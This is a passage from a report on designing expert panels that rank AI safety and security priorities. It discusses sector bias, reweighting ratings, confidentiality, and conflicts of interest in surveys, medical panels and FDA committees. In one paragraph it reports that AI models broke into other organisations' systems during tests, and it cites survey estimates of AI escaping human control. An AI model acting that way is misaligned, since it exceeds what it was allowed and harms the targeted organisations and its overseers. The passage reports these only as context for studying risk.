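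In an earlier survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked 51 people from AI labs, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the labs should do to be safe. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks.) On average, people from the labs agreed with the statements more than people from the other two groups did, even though industry members might be expected to resist extra duties.

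One possible reason is that lab staff who answer a survey about safety work on safety and want their employers to do more of it. Some labs already followed some of the practices, so their staff could endorse them without expecting new costs. Agreeing with a general statement also doesn't commit anyone to spending money. An organiser therefore can't assume that industry members will always lower the ratings for safety measures, or that adjusting their ratings by a fixed amount will correct for industry's interests.

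Of the 111 respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked for the Defense Department and 36% for the State Department. The figures combine current and former officials, so someone who left the Pentagon for an AI company would still count. Former officials bring useful experience, but they may not see AI risks as their successors do.

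When the survey asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation was second, at 51%. Weaknesses in the security of AI systems and people gradually handing over control to AI were each chosen by 39%. Weapons and cyberattacks also came first in Saeri and colleagues' vote on top concerns, but with only 26.8%.

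The questions differ too much to conclude that national security specialists worry about weapons almost three times as much as other experts do. A question about national security leads people to think of weapons and foreign enemies. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study could choose from 24 risks, and someone worried about AI-designed viruses could have voted for "dangerous capabilities" instead.

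Estimates of catastrophe are also hard to compare. In the national security survey, only 26% of respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2050. They seem much less worried than Saeri and colleagues' panel, whose average for dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5% by 2030, but their question set the threshold at more than ten million deaths. That is ten times as many as on Saeri and colleagues' scale, which also counted other kinds of harm. Timing may also matter. Saeri and colleagues' experts answered in autumn 2025, while the national security survey closed on 15 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure that such incidents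 would have influenced the results.

The survey is more useful for showing how much people within one sector can disagree. The median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%. Similarly, 39% of respondents were confident that reliable signs would precede human-level AI, and another 39% were sceptical. An organiser who recruits two or three officials therefore can't assume that they represent "the government view".

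Summaries of the survey make its respondents sound more united than they were. The median probability respondents gave for AI escaping human control within ten years was 33%, but the press release reports this as the share of respondents who expected it to happen. According to the release, a majority of national security experts also put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in return for AI leadership. That majority was about 34 people, or 61% of the 56 who gave usable answers to both questions and 31% of the full sample. Many others in the sample had declined to name an acceptable level.

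Respondents also explained why officials need people from other sectors on a panel. Many thought the national security community underestimates how fast AI is improving and lacks people who can assess it. They said this leaves the government dependent on companies whose claims it can't check, and some feared that companies would use that dependence to shape policy for profit. A panel needs engineers who understand the systems, but those who understand them best often work for the companies that sell them.

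### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Health organisations ask panels of clinicians when a treatment is appropriate, and the clinicians who know most about a treatment often provide it. In a common procedure developed at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, members rate how appropriate the treatment is for each patient description on a long list, from 1 (much more harm than good) to 9 (much more good than harm).

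Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995) compared two panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had only chiropractors, who use manipulation as a main treatment, and the other mixed several professions. The chiropractors' panel considered manipulation appropriate in more cases. Kahan and colleagues (1996) examined ratings of several procedures by doctors from different specialties. Doctors who performed a procedure rated it most favourably, followed by those in related specialties and then primary care doctors. In a later review, Hutchings and Raine (2006) also found that specialists generally tended to favour treatments their own specialty provides.

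Campbell and colleagues (1999) ran a randomised test of how panel members influence one another. They asked family doctors and health service managers in Britain to rate possible measures of the quality of primary care. After the first round, they randomly assigned members to see either both professions' results or only their own profession's. Managers gave higher ratings overall, and members who saw both sets of results moved towards the other profession's ratings. Because members influence one another, a mixed panel can produce a different result from the average of two separate panels.

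These studies are better controlled than most comparisons of AI experts, because both groups rated the same list under the same procedure. Campbell and colleagues also randomised what participants saw, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be surgeons or family doctors, so the studies still can't isolate the effect of belonging to a profession.

On an AI panel, the closest equivalent of the surgeon is a researcher who rates his or her own area. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone do this would make any bias uniform. If every group added half a point to its own field, the ranking would stay the same. The medical studies give some reason to expect researchers to overrate their own areas, but no reason to expect every group to do so equally. If one field's researchers add a full point and another's add nothing, the first field will gain an advantage in the ranking from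 its researchers' enthusiasm.

An organiser could measure how much specialists favour their own area by asking specialists in neighbouring areas to rate the same candidates. For example, a researcher who studies how to test models for hacking ability could also rate tests for deception, and vice versa. If each group rates its own area a point higher than its neighbours do, the ranking should show both ratings. If only one group does, that area should be examined more closely.

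### Better knowledge or self-interest

A difference of opinion between specialists and outsiders doesn't show that the specialists are biased. Surgeons see patients recover after operations and may know better than family doctors which patients benefit, but they also earn money and status from operating. If surgeons favor an operation because they know more, that is a reason to give them more influence, whereas self-interest would be a reason to give them less.

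A third possibility is that people choose work they already believe in. A researcher who thinks interpretability could prevent a disaster is more likely to spend a career on it than one who thinks it is hopeless. Such a researcher will rate the field highly even with no financial motive and no more relevant knowledge than a sceptic.

Suppose people who design tests for AI models rate more testing at 4.5 out of 5, and everyone else rates it at 3.5. There are several ways to investigate the difference:

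- Ask factual questions that the organiser can check. The organiser might ask how many of 20 past testing projects produced a test that an AI company used. If the specialists say 14, outsiders say 7 and the answer is 13, the specialists know more. If the answer is 7, they are too optimistic about their field.
- Give everybody the same evidence and ask again. If specialists knew something that outsiders didn't, outsiders who learn it should move towards them. A gap that remains could still come from practical experience that is hard to write down, so this test works better when it closes the gap than when it doesn't.
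- Find people with similar knowledge and less to gain, such as test designers who have left the field. If they give the same high ratings as people still in it, a current financial interest can't easily explain the gap. They may have kept old loyalties, though, or have left because they lost faith in the work.
- Compare ratings of similar projects that would benefit different people. Someone who rates audits by outside companies much higher than equally thorough audits by a government agency, and works for an auditing company, may be thinking of their employer.

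No single test settles which explanation is right, and more than one may be true. For example, the specialists might correctly judge that testing deserves a 4, then add half a point because it is their own work. Existing studies of AI priorities don't include the comparisons needed to separate these two effects.

Until an organiser has such evidence, publishing the specialists' and outsiders' averages separately is safer than adjusting either. The gap between them may be useful to a funder. If engineers at AI companies think a safeguard would be easy to adopt and academics think it would be hard, the funder can ask the engineers how they would do it before spending any money.

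### Reweighting by sector

A panel's average rating can change even if no member's opinion does. In this invented example, an organiser asks 40 people in two successive years how important it is for outsiders to audit AI companies. Each sector's average rating is the same in both years, but more people from industry take part in the second.

| Sector | Average rating | Members in first year | Members in second year |
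|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 2.8 | 10 | 25 |
| Government | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Academia | 4.4 | 25 | 10 |

To get the panel's average, multiply each sector's average by its number of members, add the results and divide by 40:

First year: (10 × 2.8 + 5 × 3.6 + 25 × 4.4) / 40 = 3.90

Second year: (25 × 2.8 + 5 × 3.6 + 10 × 4.4) / 40 = 3.30

A newspaper could report that experts have lost confidence in audits when only the panel's membership has changed. The ranking could change too. If every sector rated another project 3.5 in both years, audits would rank above it in the first year and below it in the second.

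Reweighting to equal sectors removes the effect of the numbers. The organiser averages the three sector averages, so that each counts for a third:

(2.8 + 3.6 + 4.4) / 3 = 3.60

This result is the same in both years, and audits stay ahead of the other project. It shows what the panel would say if each sector had an equal vote, but it isn't a truer measure of how important audits are. An organiser who wanted industry to count for half could give it a weight of 50% and the other two sectors 25% each. The average would then be 3.40, which puts the other project first. The organiser should therefore choose the weights before seeing the ratings, and publish the unweighted average as well.

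Weighting the sectors equally also gives each member of a small sector much more influence. If one of the five government members lowered their rating of audits from 4 to 1, the ordinary average would fall by 3/40, or 0.075. The government average would fall by 0.6, so the reweighted average would fall by a third of that, or 0.2, which is enough to put audits below the other project.

The problem would be severe for a panel like that of Saeri and colleagues, who suggest that future studies could use reweighting to represent stakeholder groups better. The panel's known members fall roughly into four groups: 156 at universities and other research organisations, 39 at companies, 12 in government and 20 elsewhere. If each group had equal weight, one government member would count as much as 13 researchers.

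The cost in precision is easy to estimate if opinions vary about equally within each group. Square each group's weight, divide it by the number of members in the group, add the results and divide 1 by the total:

1 / (0.25² / 156 + 0.25² / 39 + 0.25² / 12 + 0.25² / 20) ≈ 97

The reweighted average of 227 people's ratings would be about as precise as an unweighted average of 97 people's. About a third of the panel rated each risk, so the reweighted average for a single risk would be about as precise as an unweighted average of 32 people's ratings. Reweighting also can't correct for self-selection within a sector. If only worried officials answer, giving them more weight shifts the result further toward their concerns.

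Recruiting enough people at the start is therefore better. Sixteen ratings from one sector are usually enough to detect a difference of about one point between that sector and a much larger group. If each member rates a third of the risks, the organiser needs 48 officials to get 16 ratings per risk, four times as many as Saeri and colleagues had. An organiser who can find only 12 could ask them all to rate the same eight risks, the ones where government action matters most. Each of those risks would then get 12 ratings, but no official would rate the other 16 risks.

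## What confidentiality changes

Before officials agree to join a panel, they will want to know who will see their answers. A government scientist may think her own department's programme is a waste of money, and an engineer may think his employer's safeguards are weak. Neither is likely to write that on a form a manager could read. Organisers usually promise that answers will be "anonymous" or "confidential", but both words have several meanings, and a promise may keep an answer from some readers but not others.

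### Who doesn't get to know

Organisers can hide a member's answers from the other members, so that a junior researcher doesn't defer to a famous one. They can also hide the answers from the public, which protects the member from employers and journalists.

Members may also want to hide their answers from the organiser, especially if the organiser funds their research. An outside firm can run the survey and pass on the answers without names. The organiser then can't ask a member what an odd answer meant. If the study has several rounds, each member also needs a private code so that the firm can match their answers from one round to the next.

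A panel can also keep secret who took part. An AI company may not care what one employee thinks about AI risk but still object to being named in a report that calls its products dangerous.

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, members saw one another's answers without names. Some record must still have linked each member's answers across rounds, because the survey filled in earlier answers. Participation was much more open. The study names 188 authors, many of whom served on the panel, and acknowledges 54 more experts by name, along with others who preferred to remain anonymous. Members could therefore take public credit without revealing their ratings.

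Gekker and colleagues handled confidentiality differently at each stage. They took notes on their five opening interviews but didn't record or transcribe them. The 14 workshop members rated projects independently, then explained their reasoning to one another in small groups. Seven outside experts estimated effort in individual calls, and only the research team could see their scores.

| Exercise | What other members learned | What the public learned | Who took part |
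|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Ratings and comments without names | Group results, selected comments and data without names | Many named, others anonymous by choice |
| AI security interviews | Nothing | General themes | Unnamed, listed one by one with sector and field |
| AI security workshop | Reasons, heard in person | Average ratings and their spread | Unnamed, counted by sector and expertise |
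| Effort scores | Nothing | Cost-effectiveness figures based partly on the scores | Unnamed, with a general description of their experience |

### The Chatham House Rule in practice

The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, so participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it, who the speaker works for, or who else was there.

Under the Rule, everyone in the room still knows who said what, so an official who criticises an AI company's security may be doing so in front of one of its engineers. The Rule also has no legal force, so an organiser can do little about a member who breaks it except leave them out next time. Nor does it protect secrets, because everyone may use what they hear. If a member describes an unpublished attack on a model, the others can repeat the description as long as they don't say where it came from.

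Notes can reveal who said what. Gekker and colleagues had a notetaker in each small group, which is useful for recording arguments, but a note that "the regulator objected" identifies the speaker if only one regulator attended. It is safer to write down the objection without the job title. Members should also submit their ratings privately, as they did in this workshop, because the Rule doesn't stop a member from going along with a powerful person in the room.

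### How experts behave when others are watching

Some of the best evidence on the effects of publicity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish later ones after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it.

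Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would stop members from raising "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested a similar idea and found that members became less likely to challenge him after 1993. They studied the discussions as well as the votes, which matters because most disagreement did not appear in the votes. While Greenspan was chairman, the official dissent rate was about 7.5%, but the rate of disagreement in discussions of short-term interest rates was around 30%.

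A comparison of the years before and after 1993 can't separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy, which may have given members less to argue about. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore also compares newer members with more experienced ones. Both groups face the same economy at any given meeting, but publicity should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build. The paper counts how much members said and uses software to sort their words into topics.

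The study found two effects. In the first part of the meeting, on the state of the economy, members mostly presented material they had prepared. After 1993, relative to experienced members, newer members used more figures and covered more topics in this part, which suggests they had prepared better. The second part, on what to do about interest rates, was more spontaneous, and there newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Meetings as a whole became more scripted, with less back and forth.

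To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members took up the topics a member raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, particularly with Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But influence over what a committee discusses is only indirect evidence of better decisions. Publicity also may not make everyone conform. In some theories, experts who are sure of their ability exaggerate their views to look confident, which could be a problem on a panel of well-known AI researchers.

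The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a narrower change to how its committees of outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members used to vote aloud, one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. In 2007 the FDA began moving to simultaneous voting, in which members vote without seeing each other's votes, then state their votes and reasons for the public record.

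Urfalino and Costa (2015) found that unanimous votes were less common when committee members voted simultaneously than when they voted in sequence. The committees were judging different drugs before and after the change in procedure, so the drugs could account for some of the difference. Newham and Midjord used a statistical model of the sequential votes to separate members who followed earlier voters from members who reached the same view from the same evidence. They also found signs of herding.

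An invented example shows how much herding can matter. Suppose each of 12 members has an 80% chance of favouring a drug, independently of the others. If they vote simultaneously, the chance of a unanimous yes is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If they vote one after another and the last six always copy a unanimous first six, the chance is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Unanimity becomes almost four times as likely, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug.

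The members of both committees were publicly known throughout, so these studies can't show what full anonymity would do. They do suggest that an AI panel could benefit from having members prepare written evidence under their own names, which gives them a reason to do it well, and then rate the candidates privately and simultaneously. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on AI priorities. It also won't suit members who can't let anyone know they took part.

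Members changed their behaviour even though most readers would not see the transcripts for five years. An organiser who plans to release named answers later should tell members before they answer, and expect some of the effects of immediate publication.

### What members still can't say

Anonymity protects panelists from the consequences of their opinions, but it doesn't permit them to reveal information that belongs to somebody else. An engineer who describes an employer's unreleased model to a panel has disclosed a trade secret, even if the notes omit the engineer's name. An official who shares classified information with people who aren't cleared may have committed a crime. Officials may also need permission to discuss policy in public, even when nothing they want to say is secret.

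Employment terms can go further and restrict opinions. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them for life from criticising the company, and from saying that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then dropped the ban from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

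When some former OpenAI staff were bound by non-disparagement agreements, a panel might have counted them as independent even though they could not criticise the company. Asking members to disclose such agreements would not have solved this, because these staff were forbidden to do so. An organiser can instead let everyone skip any question without giving a reason, and report how often members from each sector did so if the groups are large enough to protect anonymity.

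Whistleblowers have since gained some protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to authorities such as the state attorney general or to responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report concerns anonymously and internally. These protections don't necessarily cover comments in a survey, so an organiser shouldn't suggest that joining a panel is a safe way to expose wrongdoing.

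Some members can base a rating on secret information but can't share that information to explain it. Suppose an intelligence officer gives protection against model theft a 5 and writes only "I can't explain". The officer may know of several thefts, or may be overconfident. The other members can't tell which, so they learn little from the answer. This weakens any procedure that depends on members exchanging reasons, and the subjects affected are those where officials have the most to add. In Gekker and colleagues' ranking, sharing threat intelligence with AI companies came second in importance, so their panel evidently considered this barrier a serious problem outside the panel too.

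### Private work that looks like neglect

A funder who wants to support neglected work needs to know what others are already doing. Gekker and colleagues searched papers, reports, company blogs and other public sources for existing efforts on each project, and also asked around. They admit that they will still have missed some private work, especially in industry and government.

Their cost-effectiveness formula shows how an effort that nobody can see affects a project's score:

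cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula splits the credit for a project equally among all efforts, including the new one a funder might pay for. A hidden effort therefore lowers the score most for projects that look most neglected. If the researchers found no existing efforts, one hidden effort raises the number sharing the credit from 1 to 2 and halves the score. If they found nine, it raises the number from 10 to 11, and the score falls by only about 9%.

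Gekker and colleagues list 20 scores, and the third-highest, 1.27, went to specifications for expert "red-teaming", in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. AI companies might well have such specifications and keep them private. If the search found no existing efforts, a single hidden one would lower the score to about 0.64 and the project's rank to sixth.

That reduction may be too large, however, because the formula treats secret and shared efforts as equally good substitutes for new work. A specification that one company keeps to itself does little for other companies, so a public version could still be worth funding. An organiser could recalculate the ranking with one and then three hidden efforts added to each project, and warn funders about projects whose rank drops sharply. Panel members from industry and government could also say privately whether they think the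 public count is "about right" or "much too low", if their employers allow it.

### What readers lose

Confidentiality makes it harder to check a panel's claims. Gekker and colleagues write that experts consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI capabilities. This is plausible, and officials and company staff are in a good position to know. But they don't say how many experts reported it or whether those experts had seen attacks themselves, and later researchers have no interview transcripts to consult. The lack of recordings may have made the interviewees more candid, but readers have to trust the notes.

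Readers also can't judge the experts individually. An expert listed under "government" might investigate attacks on AI companies or buy office software. Saeri and colleagues checked qualifications through screening questions at the start of their survey, and readers can look up the members who are named as authors. But they can't match those names to ratings, so they can't tell whether members with a commercial interest in the outcome answered differently.

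An independent reviewer trusted by both the members and the organiser could do some of this checking. The reviewer would see the names, confirm that members have the experience they claim, compare the ratings of particular groups, and publish a short statement of the findings without the underlying answers. Members who fear exposure may reasonably object to one more person seeing their names, so the organiser needs to mention the reviewer in the invitation.

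### Four officials in a table

The AI security workshop had seven members from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Readers would learn much more from a breakdown by sector than from one average for all 14 people, but the breakdown could also reveal what the government members said.

Suppose the panel rates a proposal for government background checks on AI companies' staff, from 1 to 5, and the organiser publishes a government average of 2.00. The four ratings must add up to 8, which leaves five possibilities:

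- 1, 1, 1, 5
- 1, 1, 2, 4
- 1, 1, 3, 3
- 1, 2, 2, 3
- 2, 2, 2, 2

If the organiser publishes a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73 for four officials' answers, the answers must be 1, 1, 1 and 5. The official who answered 5 knows that the other three each answered 1. A manager who knows which four officials attended has a 75% chance of being right when guessing that a particular one answered 1.

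This example is typical. Four ratings from 1 to 5 can form 70 different combinations, ignoring order. The average and standard deviation together identify 56 of them exactly and narrow each of the other 14 to two possibilities. An average of 1.00 or 5.00 is enough by itself to reveal every rating.

Leaving the government row out of the table may not be enough. If the whole panel's average is 3.50, industry's is 4.00 and civil society's is 3.00, anyone can work out the missing figure:

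(14 × 3.50 − 7 × 4.00 − 3 × 3.00) / 4 = 3.00

To prevent this, the organiser has to withhold a second sector's figure as well, or combine two sectors. Government and civil society together would have seven members. That is safer, but it hides any disagreement between the two, which may be what readers wanted to know. The organiser could instead average the officials' ratings across a group of related projects. With eight projects, the figure would rest on 32 ratings and reveal little about any one of them. It could still show that officials cared more than company staff about, say, protecting hardware.

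Many statistical agencies withhold figures for groups below a minimum size, such as five or ten people. On an expert panel, the minimum should apply to the number of ratings used for each figure, because members skip questions. The 12 government members of Saeri and colleagues' panel, for example, would have supplied only about four ratings per risk.

Comments and data files can also reveal who took part. Gekker and colleagues list their five interviewees separately, and one row describes a person from the UK government who works on cybersecurity. A colleague who knew about the interview could recognise that person. Comments can identify people through an unusual job, a favourite example or a turn of phrase. Naming the panel members makes this easier, because readers can compare the comments with those people's other writing.

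Experts may still be identifiable from their answers after their names are removed from a data file. If each expert chooses eight of 24 risks to rate, there are 735,471 possible sets. Some sets will be common because experts don't choose at random, but someone who knows a colleague's interests well could often find that colleague's row, especially if it also gives a region and type of employer. Sweeney (2000) estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode were enough to uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Members of a small professional field are probably easier to find.

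### What to promise and what to publish

A promise of confidentiality should describe what will happen to an answer. For a Delphi study, the invitation might read:

> Other members will see your ratings and comments without your name. Two members of the research team hold a key that links them to you, and will delete it when the study ends. We will publish averages only where at least ten people answered, and will show you any of your comments we want to quote. After you have read the final draft, you can decide whether we name you. We ask you not to tell us anything you are not allowed to disclose.

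The organiser should also state any limits on the promise of confidentiality. A court may order the release of records, and a public body may have to release them under a freedom of information law. In the United States, many groups that advise federal agencies must meet in public and make their papers available. A government department may therefore be unable to offer as much privacy as a university could, and should check what it can offer before it invites anyone.

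Organisers can publish a good deal without exposing anyone. Readers need to know how many people in each sector received invitations and how many answered, what qualified them, and who could see their answers at each stage. They also need the number of ratings behind every average and the spread for the whole panel. Breakdowns by sector are worth including where the groups are large enough. Where they aren't, the organiser can ask the four officials whether they would publish a joint comment, in their own words, that all four have approved.

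## What members stand to gain or lose

Members may have an interest in the panel's conclusion because it affects their income, career or employer. This matters more if the ranking will decide a budget than if it will only appear in a paper. Anonymity lets members say what they think, but it also hides whether a rating would benefit the person who gave it. Some organisers pay members for accurate answers, which gives them a reason to be careful and honest.

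### How a stake changes a rating

An engineer with shares in an auditing company gains if a panel recommends audits, and an official's agency may gain staff if the panel backs a programme the agency would run. A few members may exaggerate the benefits of what they favour on purpose, but others will do it without noticing, because someone who has spent years on audits easily remembers the ones that found serious flaws and looks harder for mistakes in evidence that audits don't work. This can happen even when a member has no money at stake. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias", which comes from a member's own convictions, as a separate problem from financial conflicts.

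How the ranking will be used can affect how members score. Suppose a member thinks project A deserves a 4 and project B a 3, but would like to work on B. If the ranking will only appear in a paper, the member has little reason to lie. If the winning project gets ten million dollars, the member may give A a 1, and may feel justified if others seem likely to do the same. An official might also underrate a project that would create work for his own office, while sincerely believing that it isn't important. But if nothing depends on the answers, a busy expert may rush through 60 projects.

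### When an organiser sells what the panel recommends

The AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues opens with an unusually detailed disclosure. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits security for AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and co-wrote and reviewed parts of the text. The disclosure lists four recommendations that could expand Irregular's market: red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, more security standards, and public-private partnerships to invest in security. Another author, Everett Smith, worked on the agenda while at RAND and co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up whose tools for monitoring AI agents match the agenda's recommendations on agents.

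Among these projects, auditing protocols ranked second for cost-effectiveness, just ahead of red-teaming specifications. Gekker and colleagues name two projects that made the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: auditing protocols, which suit Irregular, and a risk-management framework for AI agents, which suits Watertight AI. These rankings don't prove bias, since the founders may believe in their products and independent experts may agree with them.

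Workshop members and outside experts supplied the ratings, but the research team drew up the first list of projects, counted existing efforts and combined the figures. Auditing protocols ranked eighth for importance, so they would have made the agenda without the cost-effectiveness formula. Red-teaming specifications scored 18.00 for importance, lower than 15 of the other 19 projects with published scores. They are on the agenda because of the formula, which depends more on the team's own decisions than the importance ratings do.

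Counting existing efforts takes judgement. The agenda's two researchers included an effort only if it was aimed specifically at the project and large enough to make substantial progress. People could reasonably disagree about whether a company's private red-teaming service qualifies. The researchers searched separately and then settled their differences, which would reveal efforts that one of them had missed but not an assumption they both made.

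### What the reviewers could detect

RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the affected organisations. It asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

Reviewers can use questions like these to find a leading interview question, a flattering project description or a recommendation that goes beyond the evidence. They are much less likely to notice that a rival project is missing from the list or that nobody thought to invite a particular expert. Without recordings of the opening interviews, they also can't tell whether a neutral interviewer would have heard different priorities. The disclosure covers the authors but not the 14 workshop members, half of whom came from industry. It also leaves out what the reviewers concluded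 and whether the authors changed anything in response.

In a large randomized trial, showing reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements made no difference to any of their quality ratings. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the trial, which involved 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal. An abstract of the trial, *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, adds that reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. The disclosure says research has demonstrated that telling reviewers about conflicts sharpens their scrutiny, but it cites no study.

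*Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), a news release from UCSF, where some of the researchers worked, suggests that the reviewers lacked clear guidance on how to use the disclosures. RAND's reviewers had two specific questions to answer, so they may have done better, but the trial didn't test that.

A disclosure also helps only people who see it. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the company's announcement of the agenda, lists "assessment protocols" among the most cost-effective priorities but doesn't mention that Irregular sells assessments. An organiser in Irregular's position could reduce the need for disclosure by having someone with no stake draw up the list, count existing efforts and set the formula before anyone sees a rating.

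### A bank that reviewed the questions

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. According to their funding statement, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The five core researchers declare no competing interests.

A bank doesn't sell AI audits, so its interest in the ranking is less direct than Irregular's. But it could still care about how a study's questions on fraud are worded, or whether AI developers or the companies that use AI are held responsible for losses. There is no sign that the bank tried to influence either. Irregular's disclosure names the recommendations that readers should check, but the funding statement doesn't say what the bank commented on. Publishing the bank's comments, or stating that it had none, would have let readers judge its influence.

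Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panel members may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only group results limits the influence of those interests. But anonymity doesn't change what members own or hope to gain. Averaging the answers dilutes one person's interest, but not one that most members share, such as wanting more money for work on AI risk.

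### How interests affect votes on drugs

Researchers can test whether interests change experts' answers by studying the FDA's drug committees, whose members declare their ties to drug companies. The committees' votes matter to those companies. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA acted in line with its committees in most cases between 2010 and 2021.

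Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but members stood aside in only about 1% of cases. Among people at the same meeting, those with a tie to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely than those without ties to vote for the drug. This is odd, because a competitor would presumably prefer the FDA to reject it. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people who work with any drug company may be friendlier to the whole industry.

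FDA panel members' ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect on their votes, but only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison. The result was compatible with anything from a 61% lower chance of voting for the drug to a 39% higher one. The FDA may already have screened out the people with the strongest ties to the maker.

Removing everyone with any tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but it would not have reversed any result. It might have changed the result of a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, held after the study period. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the others. Without the members who had received fees, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

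*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. It reports odds ratios. A member with a 60% chance of voting for a drug has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to about 2.24, which is a 69% chance. The last column in the table applies each ratio to a hypothetical member who would have a 60% chance without any ties.

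| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 60% |
| Ties to the drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Ties only to the maker | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for the maker | 4.97 | 88% |

Someone who advises several companies may depend less on each and have less reason to please one at the expense of the others. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that ties to several companies are harmless. The study also can't show how much of the difference the ties caused, since a company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug.

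In a later study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Riskind (2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. But with a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Expertise and other personal characteristics influenced votes more than money did.

The FDA studies support asking AI panel members whether they have ties to one organisation or several, and whether those ties involve advising, ownership or research grants. "Works with industry" is too vague to capture these differences. The effects may not be the same size on AI panels, because an FDA committee votes on one company's product, while an AI panel might rate 60 projects that each help many companies a little.

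### Exclusion, disclosure and balance

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest may also exclude much of a panel's knowledge. Cooper and Riskind studied a law that had effectively kept members with conflicts off FDA committees. The average expertise of members fell sharply and votes for approval went up, which was not what Congress intended. In a Relias Media article, Pham-Kanter warns that simply counting ties means losing "some good along with the bad". An AI security panel that excluded everyone who sells audits or has worked for a leading AI company might have no members who had ever audited such a company.

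The FDA has granted waivers to committee members with conflicts of interest. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) describes rules that let a member serve if the financial interest was too small to affect their integrity, or if the need for their services outweighed the conflict. The second test is sensible if the organiser has really looked for someone else. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees they studied kept conflict rates at or below 20%, so independent experts were not always as scarce as they seemed.

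Disclosing what members stand to gain or lose lets a panel keep their expertise, but readers have to guess how much to discount their advice. Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers saw a jar of coins up close and advised people who had to estimate its value from a distance. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. They exaggerated more when they knew that the estimators would learn about this incentive, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

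Balance means adding people with opposing interests or different knowledge. According to *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, the US National Academies treat each committee as provisional until its members have discussed their views and possible conflicts. For a study of genetically engineered crops, the Academies added three members after public comments and two resignations. An AI panel could balance a company that sells audits with one that would have to pay for them. But balance doesn't work against an interest that everyone shares, and few people on a panel about AI security stand to lose if governments spend more on it.

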